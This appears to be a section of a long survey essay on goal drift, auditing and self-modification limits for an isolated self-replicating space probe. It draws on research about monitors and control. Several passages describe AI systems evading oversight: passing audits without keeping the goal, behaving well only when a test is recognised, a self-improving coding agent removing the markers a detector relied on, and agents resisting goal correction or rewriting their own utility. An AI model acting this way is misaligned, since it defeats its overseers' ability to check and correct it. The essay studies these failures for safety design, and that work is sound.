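A probe's response to a failed audit should depend on the likely cause. If the probe has learned a bad habit, it can reset its operational layer. Resetting to the latest state that passed an audit keeps the most learning, but that state may contain drift the audit missed. If the audit result is doubtful, the probe can limit itself to mapping, without mining or replicating, until a fuller audit. If it fails again straight after a reset, the fault is probably in the hardware or the launch software, and the probe should shut down.

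*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues for two control loops. A fast loop keeps restating the original goal and triggers new planning when the agent's conduct approaches the goal's limits. If violations persist, a slow loop revises the goal or asks a human. An isolated probe has nobody to ask, and revising a founding goal without authorisation would itself be goal drift, so the probe should respond to persistent violations by restricting its operation instead.

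### What the record can't settle

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what any audit of this kind can establish. In its model, a system leaves a record of everything it can read, including its inputs, internal states, outputs and logs. People set the standard the system should meet, and a monitor reads the record to judge whether the system still pursues it. Li and colleagues use "anchor" only for a point where reference information or human judgment enters from outside the record.

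Li and colleagues' first result is that a monitor can't always be right if two possible runs leave the same record but the goal has drifted in only one of them. The monitor's verdict depends only on the record, so it gives the same verdict on both runs and gets one wrong. Extra monitors that read the same record don't help. Li and colleagues compare this to checking a reference in a paper's bibliography. An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, and you can only tell them apart by searching the literature.

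The formal example is a coding agent that has to update service A and can reach it only through an alias. If the alias secretly points to service B, the agent works on the wrong service while its record looks perfect. Authenticated information about which service the alias reaches would solve the problem.

The proof takes two lines, so the result depends almost entirely on whether such pairs of runs exist. Li and colleagues say that designers have to establish this for each deployment. For the instruction to build one successor in each system, the probe's record would normally settle the matter, because the probe can count. The instruction to disturb no living world is different. Suppose two groups of makers launched probes with identical files, and one group would have wanted to protect the mat of mineral crystals while the other would not. If both probes mined the mat, they would leave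 identical records, but only one would have done what its makers wanted. (The formal result keeps the standard fixed and varies the system's surroundings, but the same reasoning applies here.)

The result rules out perfect certification but allows useful statistical checks. For example, a monitor could detect that surveys now last a tenth as long as they did at launch.

### Does a specification sealed before launch count?

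Li and colleagues define the record to include any specification the system can read. Opening a sealed file during an audit therefore brings in nothing from outside, even if the makers wrote all of it.

Li and colleagues allow people to supply an anchor when they design the system instead of while it runs. If the record is enough to determine whether the system has kept its goal, the system may then need almost no outside reference during the run. A sealed specification works this way for every question it answers. It lets an auditor reject a second successor or a plan to drain a lake full of animals.

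An isolated system can't show that its makers wrote down what they meant, settle a case they never considered, or authorise a new goal. Li and colleagues reserve authorising new goals for the people or institution with authority over the system, and they argue that AI that serves human purposes will always require human judgment. A completely isolated probe can meet that requirement only through judgments that people made before launch.

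### Certifying the probe in advance

Li and colleagues show that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will always keep its goals, so the makers have no general method for proving before launch that a probe won't need audits. For any computer program, one can build a system that pursues goal A while simulating the program one step at a time, and that switches permanently to goal B if the program stops. The system keeps goal A forever only if the program never stops, so an algorithm that could check every such system could also determine whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved no algorithm can do.

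Makers could work within this limit because they need to certify only one program. They could write it in an easily analysed form and reject any version they couldn't prove safe. The theorem also applies only to behaviour over an unlimited future. Simulation can check behaviour over any fixed period if the surroundings are known, as they are in the proof.

A more practical obstacle is that nobody knows what the probe will encounter. Its makers might prove that no instruction ever overwrites the stored goals. But to prove that the operational layer will still serve those goals after the probe has visited a thousand unfamiliar star systems, they would need to know how that layer will respond to whatever the probe finds there.

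### How often should the probe check?

Li and colleagues' third result concerns the spacing of checks. Suppose each step of the work is correct with a probability of at least p, provided all the earlier steps were correct. A run of L steps is then entirely correct with a probability of at least pᴸ. If designers want that probability to be at least τ before each check, the longest run they can allow is

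L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. With τ at 0.5, a system that gets 95% of its steps right can go 13 steps between checks, and one that gets 99.9% right can go 692.

| Chance that a step is correct (p) | Longest run for τ = 0.5 | Longest run for τ = 0.9 | Longest run for τ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 | 10 |
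| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 1,053 | 100 |

A zero means the guarantee fails after a single step. If a step is one decision about a moon, and the probe makes 20 such decisions in each star system, 692 steps would cover about 34 systems and 13 steps would cover less than one.

A target of 0.5 is lenient, since it allows an even chance that something has gone wrong by the time of the check. The check must then repair any error, and Li and colleagues assume that it repairs an incorrect state at least 99% of the time and never spoils a correct one. With p at 0.95 and checks every 13 steps, each check has at most about a 0.5% chance of leaving an error. Over 100 steps and eight checks, the chance that at least one check fails is at most 3.8%.

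That guarantee weakens with each check. After about 142 checks, the bound on the chance of at least one failure reaches 50%, and after 1,000 it exceeds 99%. These are upper limits on the risk, not estimates of it, and a later check might fix what an earlier one missed. But a frozen auditor that is given the same evidence again will probably repeat its mistake.

The makers would also have to measure p against a trusted standard, and the value would have to hold whatever the probe's history. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which some language models made more errors after making earlier ones. Learning adds a different difficulty, because a system may shorten a survey in small steps that each look correct at the time. The formula is useful for comparing schedules, but makers shouldn't rely on it to predict when a learning system will drift.

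### Which auditor?

The operational layer could audit itself, and it knows the most about its own work. But Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that language models judge their own actions too leniently. Ten models rated the same actions twice, once in the conversation where the action had apparently just taken place and once in a new conversation. In a coding test, ratings from new conversations had a 99% chance of ranking a working piece of code above a faulty one. This fell to 89% when a model rated its code in the same reply, and to 92% when it did so in the next reply.

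Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. Explicitly telling the models who the author was had little effect, and giving them more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

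A probe could remove much of this bias with few extra resources by having its operational layer judge each decision in a fresh context. Its makers would also have to test the auditor on its own decisions, because Khullar and colleagues found that testing a monitor on other systems' work can make it look more reliable than it is. A fresh context wouldn't undo drift in the learned parameters, though.

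Asking the operational layer to report its own goals is even less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds mixed evidence that models have special access to their own internal states. One model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another test, a model's judgments about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than other models' judgments did. When researchers planted hints in questions, models used the hints but mentioned them in their written reasoning in only a minority of cases.

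A model may also describe itself correctly only because training taught it the description, as *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. To test for this, the researchers inserted the pattern of a known concept into a model's internal activity and checked whether the model reported it. The models sometimes gave accurate reports that depended on their internal states, but not consistently. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a way to study the difference by training pairs of models on the same preferences, so that one reports them faithfully and the other does not. Makers might use such pairs to calibrate an auditor before launch. Without that, a probe that had learned to hurry its surveys might still recite its third instruction perfectly and claim to value life as much as ever.

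A frozen copy of the launch software hasn't learned any of the probe's habits. It needs a briefing on what has happened since launch, which raises the same difficulties as briefing a newly woken judge. If it reads the parent's log, it may continue the parent's mistakes, as the newer agents tested by Menon and colleagues did when they took over a drifted portfolio. It would be safer for the copy to examine the raw measurements and make its own decision before it sees the operational layer's decision.

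Comparing several copies of the system, each given a different briefing, can show whether the verdict depends on the briefing. The copies can also outvote an occasional error, but they can't correct a flaw in the launch software, because they all share it.

Neighbouring probes have different hardware and experience, which makes them more independent auditors. But a neighbour ten light-years away needs at least twenty years to return a verdict, and it has only the data that the audited probe chose to send. It also came from the same seed and may have drifted in the same direction after visiting similar barren systems.

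The example probe's newly built successor is a better candidate to audit it. Before the two leave for different stars, the successor is in the same star system, with fresh software and its own instruments. It could repeat part of the parent's survey, compare the results and approve or refuse the parent's departure. This wouldn't protect against a parent that builds altered successors. It would also come too late to save a moon that the parent had already mined for parts, so the parent would still need another audit before mining.

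### Supervision, retesting and resets

In their Forethought analysis, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose giving less power to systems that have acted and learned for a long time and more to relatively unchanged ones. Constant resets would keep every system unchanged but prevent it from doing skilled work. They therefore suggest that less experienced systems supervise the experienced ones and keep testing their loyalty.

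A supervisor in this scheme doesn't need to understand every decision. A copy that has never studied drilling may not know which of two drills is better, but it can still stop the probe from drilling into an inhabited lake. Forethought describes how this might work for research. An institution experiments to find the smallest change to a trusted system that gives it a new skill, then tests the changed system thoroughly. Copies that have spent much less time on the subject must approve each new design before anyone uses it.

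Supervisors can check whether a worker's goal matches their own understanding of it, or check only that the worker intends to follow a central interpreter. For complex goals, Forethought prefers the central interpreter, because an unsure worker can consult it and all workers follow the same rulings. The speed of light rules out a single interpreter for the whole Galaxy, but each probe could have its own, which its separate mining and manufacturing modules would follow.

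Resets make both supervision and testing easier. A system that returns to its starting state every month can drift for only a month, and testers need to consider only the inputs it could receive in that time. Resetting on a fixed schedule, rather than only after a failed audit, also removes harmful habits that the audit can't detect.

The tests would put the system in simulations of important situations to see how it behaves. Forethought would run more of them for high-stakes cases. It would start with tests that need few resources and move to more demanding ones only if the results or other evidence raised suspicion. It also notes that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if applied to human minds, and may do so for AI systems that can suffer.

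An institution can run thousands of tests at once, while a probe has to share its computer between testing and its other work. However, the probe could run many more tests during a century-long voyage between stars, when it usually has little else to decide, than it could before an urgent manoeuvre.

### When the auditor drifts too

An auditor that learns alongside the system it checks may come to accept habits it should reject. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that evaluators that evolve with a system can lose their reference points, and says that people must be able to test a standard independently of the rule the system is revising. A constraint that held for one version of an evaluator may fail after the evaluator changes.

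An auditor's reference point can drift even if its software never changes. Suppose each audit allows surveys to be up to 5% shorter than they were at the previous audit, and the probe shortens them by 5% every time. The probe passes every audit, but after fifty audits a ten-year survey lasts about nine months. If the auditor instead compared each survey with the standard set at launch, the probe would fail the second audit.

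Testers can also drift because they are exposed to the same information as the system. An argument that changed the operational layer's goals may also change the goals of any copy that examines it. Forethought hopes that a few testers would remain unaffected, raise the alarm and have both the system and the other testers reset. It also suggests letting testers monitor only the internal signals that would reveal a change of goals, so that they never process whatever caused it. This requires being able to interpret the system's internal computations. Forethought thinks that an institution willing to pay for it could probably achieve this eventually, but is uncertain.

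### Learning to pass the test

A system can also learn to pass the audit without keeping the goal. If the probe's audit uses 100 imaginary moons and the operational layer trains on the results, it may get better at those 100 moons while still neglecting real ones. This requires no intention to deceive. Resetting the system only after failed audits has a similar effect. If learning produces 1,000 harmful habits over the mission and the audit detects 990 of them, the resets will leave the ten it can't detect, and the probe will pass its audits despite them.

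A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only then. Forethought replies that testers at least as capable as the system would notice any clue that gives a test away, and could remove it. They could also use transparency tools to check whether the system was trying to detect tests, or even to make it believe it wasn't being tested. If the system is slightly more capable than any single tester, Forethought suggests having several testers with more computing power check each decision.

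Some situations are easy to recognise but nearly impossible to fake. Forethought gives the example of the factors of a very large number. Anyone can check them by multiplication, but the testers might be unable to find them. A system could therefore pass every test and misbehave only once it saw the real factors. For a probe, a century of consistent measurements from a real star system might be just as hard to fake. Forethought proposes supervising the system whenever it meets an input that testers could not have produced. The example probe would meet such inputs at every star, so it would need supervision throughout its surveys, and tests during the voyage couldn't replace that supervision.

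### Experiments with reminders and supervisors

The simplest correction is to repeat the goal. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested this on three open language models that played customers with shopping or travel goals. At each turn they measured how far the model's predictions differed from those of GPT-4.1, which was given the original goal. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns usually reduced the difference immediately. For the smallest LLaMA model, the estimated level at which the difference settled fell from 20.4 to 17.6. In some cases the drift later resumed.

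Dongre and colleagues conclude that drift tends to settle at a stable level instead of growing without limit. To support this, they fitted a line to the change in the difference from one turn to the next:

ΔD = a + bD

A negative b means that large differences tend to shrink, and the stable level is −a/b. But a series of unrelated random numbers would also give a negative b, because an unusually high value is usually followed by a lower one. The conversations also lasted only about ten turns, and part of the measured difference must come from comparing two different models. The study is fair evidence that reminders help over a short period, but it provides little evidence about what happens over centuries.

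A supervisor that responds to what the system does can work better than a fixed reminder. In *ANCHOR*, a separate language model reviewed the tasks, reasoning and results of models that were training themselves, and pointed out problems without supplying solutions. This supervision did better than a fixed set of written rules in 25 of 30 comparisons, which covered five measures of skill and safety for each of six models. Reviewing about 30% to 40% of the steps gave most of the benefit.

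Supervision didn't always fully undo the damage. In a coding model with 7 billion parameters, self-training raised the success rate of attacks from 18.2% to 21.1%, and supervision lowered it to 16.2%. In a smaller model, the rate rose from 15.6% to 24.1%, and supervision lowered it only to 22.5%. The most useful feedback was whether the models' code worked when it ran. A probe can get that kind of feedback on its drills and engines, but it can't test whether its makers would have considered a moon alive.

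A poor supervisor can make things worse. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) used one language model to watch another search for answers to questions and to intervene when it lost track of the goal. Without special training, the supervisor raised the average score by 1.84 points. After training on which interventions led to right answers, it raised the score by 6.66 points, with about one intervention per question.

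The researchers then applied the method to a team of five agents with different roles. When an untrained supervisor intervened at every handover between agents, the score fell by 7.14 points, and the team took 24 turns per question instead of 9. A trained supervisor with the same schedule raised the score by 5.34 points. These agents were wasting effort on side questions rather than permanently changing their goals, so the effects may differ in size on a probe. But the difference between the two supervisors is a good reason to train and test an auditor before launch, when people can still tell it which of its interventions were mistakes.

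## Which changes to itself should the system be allowed to make?

An audit finds a harmful change only after the probe has made it. Limits on self-modification can block some harmful changes beforehand, but strict limits also block repairs and improvements the probe may need. The possible rules are listed here from strictest to loosest.

| Rule | Example of a permitted change | What the rule relies on | Support so far |
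|---|---|---|---|
| No changes | None | Launch software that can cope with every star system | Prevents learned drift by definition |
| Parameters only | Retuning a drill controller | Goals that learning can't reach | Tests on language models show drift |
| Proved changes | A new planner, after a proof that it serves the goals better | True axioms and proofs the probe can find | A theoretical design |
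| Tested changes | A new planner that does better in simulated landings | Tests that resemble what the probe will meet | Working systems, with known failures |
| Any change the agent chooses | Rewriting anything, including the goals | An agent that wants to keep its goals and chooses well | Proved for ideal agents, but can fail for imperfect ones |

### Fixed code and changing parameters

A probe that could change nothing about itself would never learn a bad habit, but it also couldn't move its software away from a dead memory chip, as engineers did for Voyager 1. One compromise is to fix the code and let learning adjust only the parameters. How well this protects the goals depends on where they are stored. In a language model, the code that runs the network is short, and the parameters hold nearly everything the model has learned, including whatever goals it has. Liu and colleagues studied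 self-training that changed only the parameters, and the models still came to refuse fewer harmful requests.

A cap on the size of the learned model could also help preserve the system's ability to learn. Wang, Dorchen and Jin, in *On The Statistical Limits Of Self-improving Agents*, prove that changes which improve an agent's performance can also destroy its ability to learn. A more flexible model may fit past data better, so an agent that judges changes by performance will choose it. But a model flexible enough to fit anything can memorise its data without finding a rule that works on new cases. They show that general guarantees of learning hold only if a single limit on flexibility applies to every model the agent could turn itself into. If the example probe had seen only two living worlds, a huge model might memorise both and miss the third.

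Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, doubts that fixed parts would constrain a system of human-level intelligence or beyond. He argues that the adaptable parts will often find ways around the fixed ones, and that the system might persuade or bribe people and other AIs to alter the parts it can't alter itself. He presents this as a strong feeling, not a result. An isolated probe has nobody nearby to bribe, but the argument about adaptable parts still applies. For example, a fixed rule might forbid mining on any moon that a fixed classifier labels as living. The learning part could get around the rule without changing either one, by collecting too little data for the classifier to label the moon as living.

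### Changes that come with a proof

A looser rule would let the probe rewrite any part of itself, provided it first proved that the change was an improvement. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, works this way. Its initial code includes a program that searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the utility function and all of the initial code, including the proof searcher. The machine makes a rewrite as soon as it proves that the rewrite is useful.

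The machine may rewrite any part of itself, but only if the replacement meets its original standards. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) quotes Schmidhuber's conditions, under which the machine may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from the original axioms, and may change its utility function only if the new values are "provably better according to the old ones".

Requiring a proof before each change would block some of the changes that cause drift. Suppose the probe considers removing the check that keeps mining machines off inhabited moons, because the check has never triggered. A system that learns from experience might remove it for that reason. A Gödel machine would first have to prove that removing the check raises expected utility. If removing it saves 0.1 points per moon and mining an inhabited moon loses 1,000, no such proof exists unless the chance that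 the check would save any given moon is below 1 in 10,000.

The proof is only as good as the axioms, however. Even if the rewritten permission checkers in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues had been proved correct under the original rules, they would still have failed under the new ones. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* objects more broadly that a Gödel machine can never get beyond what its initial axioms imply. That limit is much of the appeal for makers who want a probe to keep its founding goals. But it also prevents the machine from proving anything useful about a mat of mineral crystals if its axioms don't define what makes a thing alive.

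Proofs are also very hard to find. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a proposal for self-improving assistants, calls the proof requirement intractable in practice. For example, nobody knows how to prove from axioms about a neural network and the moon that the network has become better at telling ice from rock.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

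Requiring proof creates a logical problem when the probe has to approve a redesigned successor that will make its own decisions. The probe can't examine each decision in advance, because the successor will visit moons the probe has never seen. It needs a general argument that all the successor's actions will be safe, because the successor acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and everything it proves is true.

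Löb's theorem blocks the claim that everything the successor proves is true. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) states the theorem for any logical system Σ at least as powerful as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers:

if Σ ⊢ (Prov(X) → X), then Σ ⊢ X

Here ⊢ means "proves", and Prov(X) means that Σ can prove X. So the system can prove "if Σ can prove X, then X is true" only when it can also prove X itself. If it could prove this conditional for every X, it could also prove false statements such as 0 = 1.

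If parent and successor use the same logic, the parent can trust the successor's verdict on the lake only by proving that if the logic proves draining the lake is safe, then draining it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the parent can prove this only if it can already prove that draining the lake is safe. It would therefore have to settle every case itself before approving the successor.

LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. Agents "tile" when they create similar or better versions of themselves, which do the same in turn, like tiles repeating across a floor. The obstacle also affects a machine that rewrites itself. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) points out that such a machine can't even affirm that its reasoning before the rewrite was sound.

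The example probe avoids the obstacle if it builds every successor from the frozen seed, because the makers have already approved that design and the parent probe doesn't have to. The obstacle matters if the parent is allowed to improve the design.

One way around this is for each probe to give its successor a slightly weaker logic than its own, since a stronger logic can prove a weaker one sound. But the probes could keep weakening the logic for only a fixed number of generations, much as Ellery's generation counter eventually runs out of blank memory cells.

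*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests letting the second agent think but not act. The first agent then only has to accept particular conclusions, rather than vouch for everything the second agent might conclude, and the paper can already solve that problem. In a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of the code it may rewrite. The probe might be free to rewrite the software that looks for plans but not the software that approves them. Similarly, a commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on tiling, would like more work on systems with a "fixed meta level" in the learning algorithm, where the AI can become very capable without being able to change everything about how it learns. The commenter expects this to make desirable properties easier to prove, but offers no proof.

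The system could also change the logic it reasons with. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces Löb's theorem to sentences in which an agent refers to its own reasoning, combined with three common assumptions about knowledge. These assumptions are that an agent knows whatever follows from what it knows, that when it knows something it knows that it knows it, and that it knows everything its logic proves. The paper shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that reason about themselves, and it constructs two logics that avoid the problem. These results are theoretical, and a probe couldn't determine its successor's goals just by using a safe logic.

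Probabilistic reasoning may offer a simpler solution. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for it, and *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. The paper defines an agent as trusting a later version of itself if it has the chance to modify that version and doesn't prefer to. Its agents follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose the action they would have wanted to commit to before they knew which situation they would face.

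Their simplest theorem covers an agent that chooses its responses to all possible situations in one calculation. They assume that utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour, not on how it thinks. For any plan that includes self-modification, there is then an equally good plan with the same behaviour and no modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The result reveals little about trust, because the agent has made all its later decisions in advance.

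A harder theorem applies to an agent that decides one step at a time. The agent knows the rule it will use to decide later but not the decisions themselves, so its position is closer to that of a parent with its successor. Demski and colleagues need much stronger assumptions for this theorem. Each modification may change the response to only one observation, and the agent must estimate the value of its future best choice as accurately as if it knew the choice. They compare the second requirement to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

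Demski and colleagues describe these results as mathematical sketches and call the restrictions on self-modification severe. They also point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself is good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. For a probe deciding whether to alter every later generation, this is a strong reason to avoid permanent changes and prefer reversible ones.

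### Changes that pass tests

Working systems mostly skip proof and rely on tests. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* gives the example of Gödel Agent, a 2024 system in which a language model can rewrite its own logic. The system is named after Schmidhuber's machine but uses evaluation in place of proof.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that edits its own source code but not the language model it runs on. It tests each new version on programming problems and keeps an archive of earlier versions that it can branch from. In one experiment, its success rate on a standard benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. In another, researchers scored versions on how well they avoided falsely claiming to have used tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on.

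The self-modifying assistants that Das and colleagues tested and the permission checkers that Zhang and colleagues studied failed in a similar way. In all three cases, self-modification improved what the tests measured, but harm appeared in something the tests measured badly or not at all.

A probe would find rare harms especially hard to test for. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that a new planner would mistakenly mine fewer than one living moon in 1,000. It would need about 3,000 simulated living moons without a single mistake, because a planner that errs once in 1,000 cases still has a 5% chance of passing:

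0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A computer could run that many simulations on a long voyage. But the simulated moons would contain only the kinds of life the makers or the probe's own model could generate, so passing the test would provide little evidence about the mat of crystals.

### An agent that wants to keep its goals

The loosest rule would allow every change and rely on the system not to want the harmful ones. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system has a drive to preserve its goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if later versions of the system still pursue it. A probe that considered deleting its third instruction would foresee that the deletion would lead it to mine living worlds. That would be a bad outcome by its present goals, so it would keep the instruction.

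Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when this argument holds. Each action in their model has two parts. The agent does something in the world, and it also chooses the policy (its rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that it will have at the next step. It may install anything it likes at any time. They compare three agents, which differ only in how they value the future:

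- Hedonistic: E_old [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₖ₊₁(hₖ) ]
- Ignorant: E_old [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ]
- Realistic: E_new [ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · uₜ(hₖ) ]

The sum runs over every step k from the present step t on, and hₖ is the history up to step k. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes later utility count for less. The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then (uₖ₊₁), while the other two agents always use the present one (uₜ). E_old is the average over futures in which the agent keeps following its current policy, whatever it installs. E_new takes into account that a modification will change how the agent acts.

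Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 and the probe earns 0.8 at every step by pursuing its founding goals, for a discounted total of 80 out of a possible 100. It discovers that it could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. After that change, it would have no reason to do anything useful and would earn only 0.1 at each later step, as measured by the founding goals.

| Agent | Value of keeping its goals | Value of the rewrite | What it does |
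|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 80 | 100 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | 80 | 80 | Has no preference |
| Realistic | 80 | 10.7 | Refuses |

Everitt and colleagues prove that a hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), by making its utility function return 1 in every situation (Theorem 14). An ignorant agent values all modifications equally, so it may damage itself by accident (Theorem 15). If a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good by its original utility function (Theorem 16).

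The proof of Theorem 16 works one step at a time. If the agent installed a policy that would act worse after some observation, its expected utility would fall, because the agent considers every observation possible. An agent that always picks the best action won't do that, and since its next policy will also pick the best action, the same argument applies at every later step. The proof covers only the situations that actually arise from the agent's choices. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as running the same plans on faster code.

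Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it enter a command to permanently set its own utility to 1. A hedonistic agent would enter the command, and might then care only about stopping anyone from reversing the change. A realistic agent wouldn't enter the command, because it would foresee that doing so would make it stop trying to win. But the realistic agent might still tamper with the chess program to make it report wins, because the theorem covers changes to the utility function, not to the evidence the agent receives.

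The theorem's assumptions fit trained systems poorly. The theorem requires an explicit utility function that expresses what the makers want, but a network's goals may be spread through its parameters. It also requires the agent to know what each modification would do. Nothing guarantees that training will produce a realistic agent. Everitt and colleagues warn that agents built to optimise their utility at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, have an incentive to modify themselves.

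Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in this model. A learning agent's behavior changes as its history grows, but the rule that determines its next action from that whole history stays fixed. Theorem 16 assumes that this rule was the best possible from the start. When the example probe shortens its surveys after nine barren systems, it hasn't modified itself in the theorem's sense, so the theorem doesn't protect against a bad way of learning.

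A realistic agent may also remove abilities that its makers wanted. If they designed it to refine its utility function as it learned more, it would have a reason to switch that learning off, because a later function would serve the present one less well. It might stop exploring for a similar reason, since exploration usually costs utility in the short run. (It would also resist anyone who tried to correct a mistaken goal.)

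Small errors in choosing can undermine the theorem as well. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied an agent whose choices may fall short of the best by up to ε. After t steps in which it could modify itself, the most it can lose is, up to a constant factor,

min( ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ) )

The loss grows because of discounting. An agent that overlooks losses worth 0.01 today can accept a change that will lose far more than 0.01 in the distant future. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the formula gives a loss of 0.03 after 100 steps, 1.5 after 500, and all 100 available points after about 920. With γ at 0.9, the maximum is 10 points, and all of them could be lost after about 67 steps. Makers could delay this by having the probe weight the near and distant future almost equally.

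If the agent always makes the best choice by its own beliefs, being able to modify itself doesn't increase the loss from its errors about the utility function or the environment. The bound on that loss doesn't grow over time, but it can be large from the start. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function could lose the agent 2 points out of 100, while an error of 0.01 in predicting the environment could lose it nearly all of them.

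These proofs cover the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that agents of this kind won't necessarily do so badly. The proofs also assume that the agent can rewrite anything at any time and that nobody can correct it. Limits on self-modification would relax the first assumption, but an isolated probe would still lack outside correction. Omohundro's argument therefore gives designers a reason to expect some resistance to obvious changes of goal, such as deleting an instruction, but it doesn't justify removing the other limits.

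### Metagoals

Goertzel would have the system pursue stability as a goal in itself. His 2024 paper defines metagoals, which are goals about how the system's other goals should change. The simplest one compares the goals G at regular intervals of length N, using some measure of distance d:

d( G(t + N), G(t) ) < c · d( G(t), G(t − N) ), with c below 1

Each change to the system's goals must be at most c times the size of the one before, where c is less than 1. If the first change has size 0.1 and c is 0.9, all the changes together cannot exceed 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. The mathematics comes from the contraction mapping theorem, under which a process that always brings any two states closer together by a fixed factor must settle at a single point.

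This inequality limits how fast the goals change but not where they end up. A probe could move some distance from its founding goals in ever smaller steps and then settle there. If it adopted the metagoal after drifting, the metagoal would help preserve the drifted goals. To anchor the goals, designers would want to measure the distance from the founding goals instead of from the previous ones.

Goertzel expects the goals to settle into small fluctuations, because random influences would keep disturbing them. He also gives looser versions in which the metagoal, and even the measure of distance, can change gradually. These would suit a system whose makers want it to develop, but they are risky for a probe. If the measure came to count the loss of the third goal as a small change, the metagoal would no longer protect that goal. Goertzel describes his proofs as rough sketches, and he proposes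 experiments but reports none.

*A Motivational Architecture for Conversational AGI* (2026) builds a related tension into conversational agents by giving them one high-level goal that favours continuity and safety limits and another that favours exploration and revision. The underlying framework formally guarantees that the combined process of interpreting a situation and choosing a response stays stable. As with the metagoals, this stability doesn't guarantee that the agent stays near its original goals.

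### Goals that grow back

In *Goals That Grow Back*, Goertzel (2026) applies the idea to damage as well as to changes that a system chooses. He argues that most present AI systems would lose a goal if someone deleted the sentence that states it. But a person who forgot the words "be honest" would still have habits, memories and relationships from which the value could regrow.

He distinguishes three degrees to which a system can have a goal. A goal is stored if the system contains a statement of it, and stable if the system's deliberate changes don't move away from it. It is possessed if the system's ordinary processes restore both the goal and its control over behaviour after damage. To make this precise, he imagines a dial that reads zero when the goal is secure. Normal operation must lower the reading, and damage may raise it only in proportion to the size of the damage.

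Goertzel reports that two safeguards are needed to preserve a goal, and neither is enough alone. A gate checks deliberate self-modifications, and a weave is the web of memories and connections from which a goal can regrow. Without a weave, the goal fades at a steady rate, because even a perfect gate doesn't stop forgetting or corruption. If there is no gate, a single approved modification can be too large for even a perfect weave to recover from.

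With both in place, the outcome depends on whether repair removes more distance than the next round of changes and damage adds. A toy rule, with the same form as the one for drift passed between generations, shows how this works. Suppose repair leaves 80% of the present distance from the goal, and each change then adds 0.1:

dₙ₊₁ = 0.8 · dₙ + 0.1

The distance settles at 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5, where repair and change cancel out. Without repair, changes in the same direction add up without limit.

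| Number of changes | Distance with repair | Distance without repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 100 |

More repair allows larger changes. If the probe completes three rounds of repair between changes, only about 51% of the distance remains each time, so changes of 0.24 lead to the same ceiling of 0.5. Goertzel therefore wants the gate to compare the size of each proposed change with the system's current capacity for repair. The gate might approve a change to a healthy system and refuse the same change while the system is still recovering from damage.

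The toy rule assumes that repair works at any distance, but real repair might fail beyond some point. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026) describes the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen's view that a system is goal-directed to the extent that disturbances don't push it out of its basin of attraction, the range of states from which it returns to the same pattern. If the probe's repair worked only up to a distance of 1, thousands of changes of 0.1 would do no lasting harm, but one change of 1.1 could be permanent.

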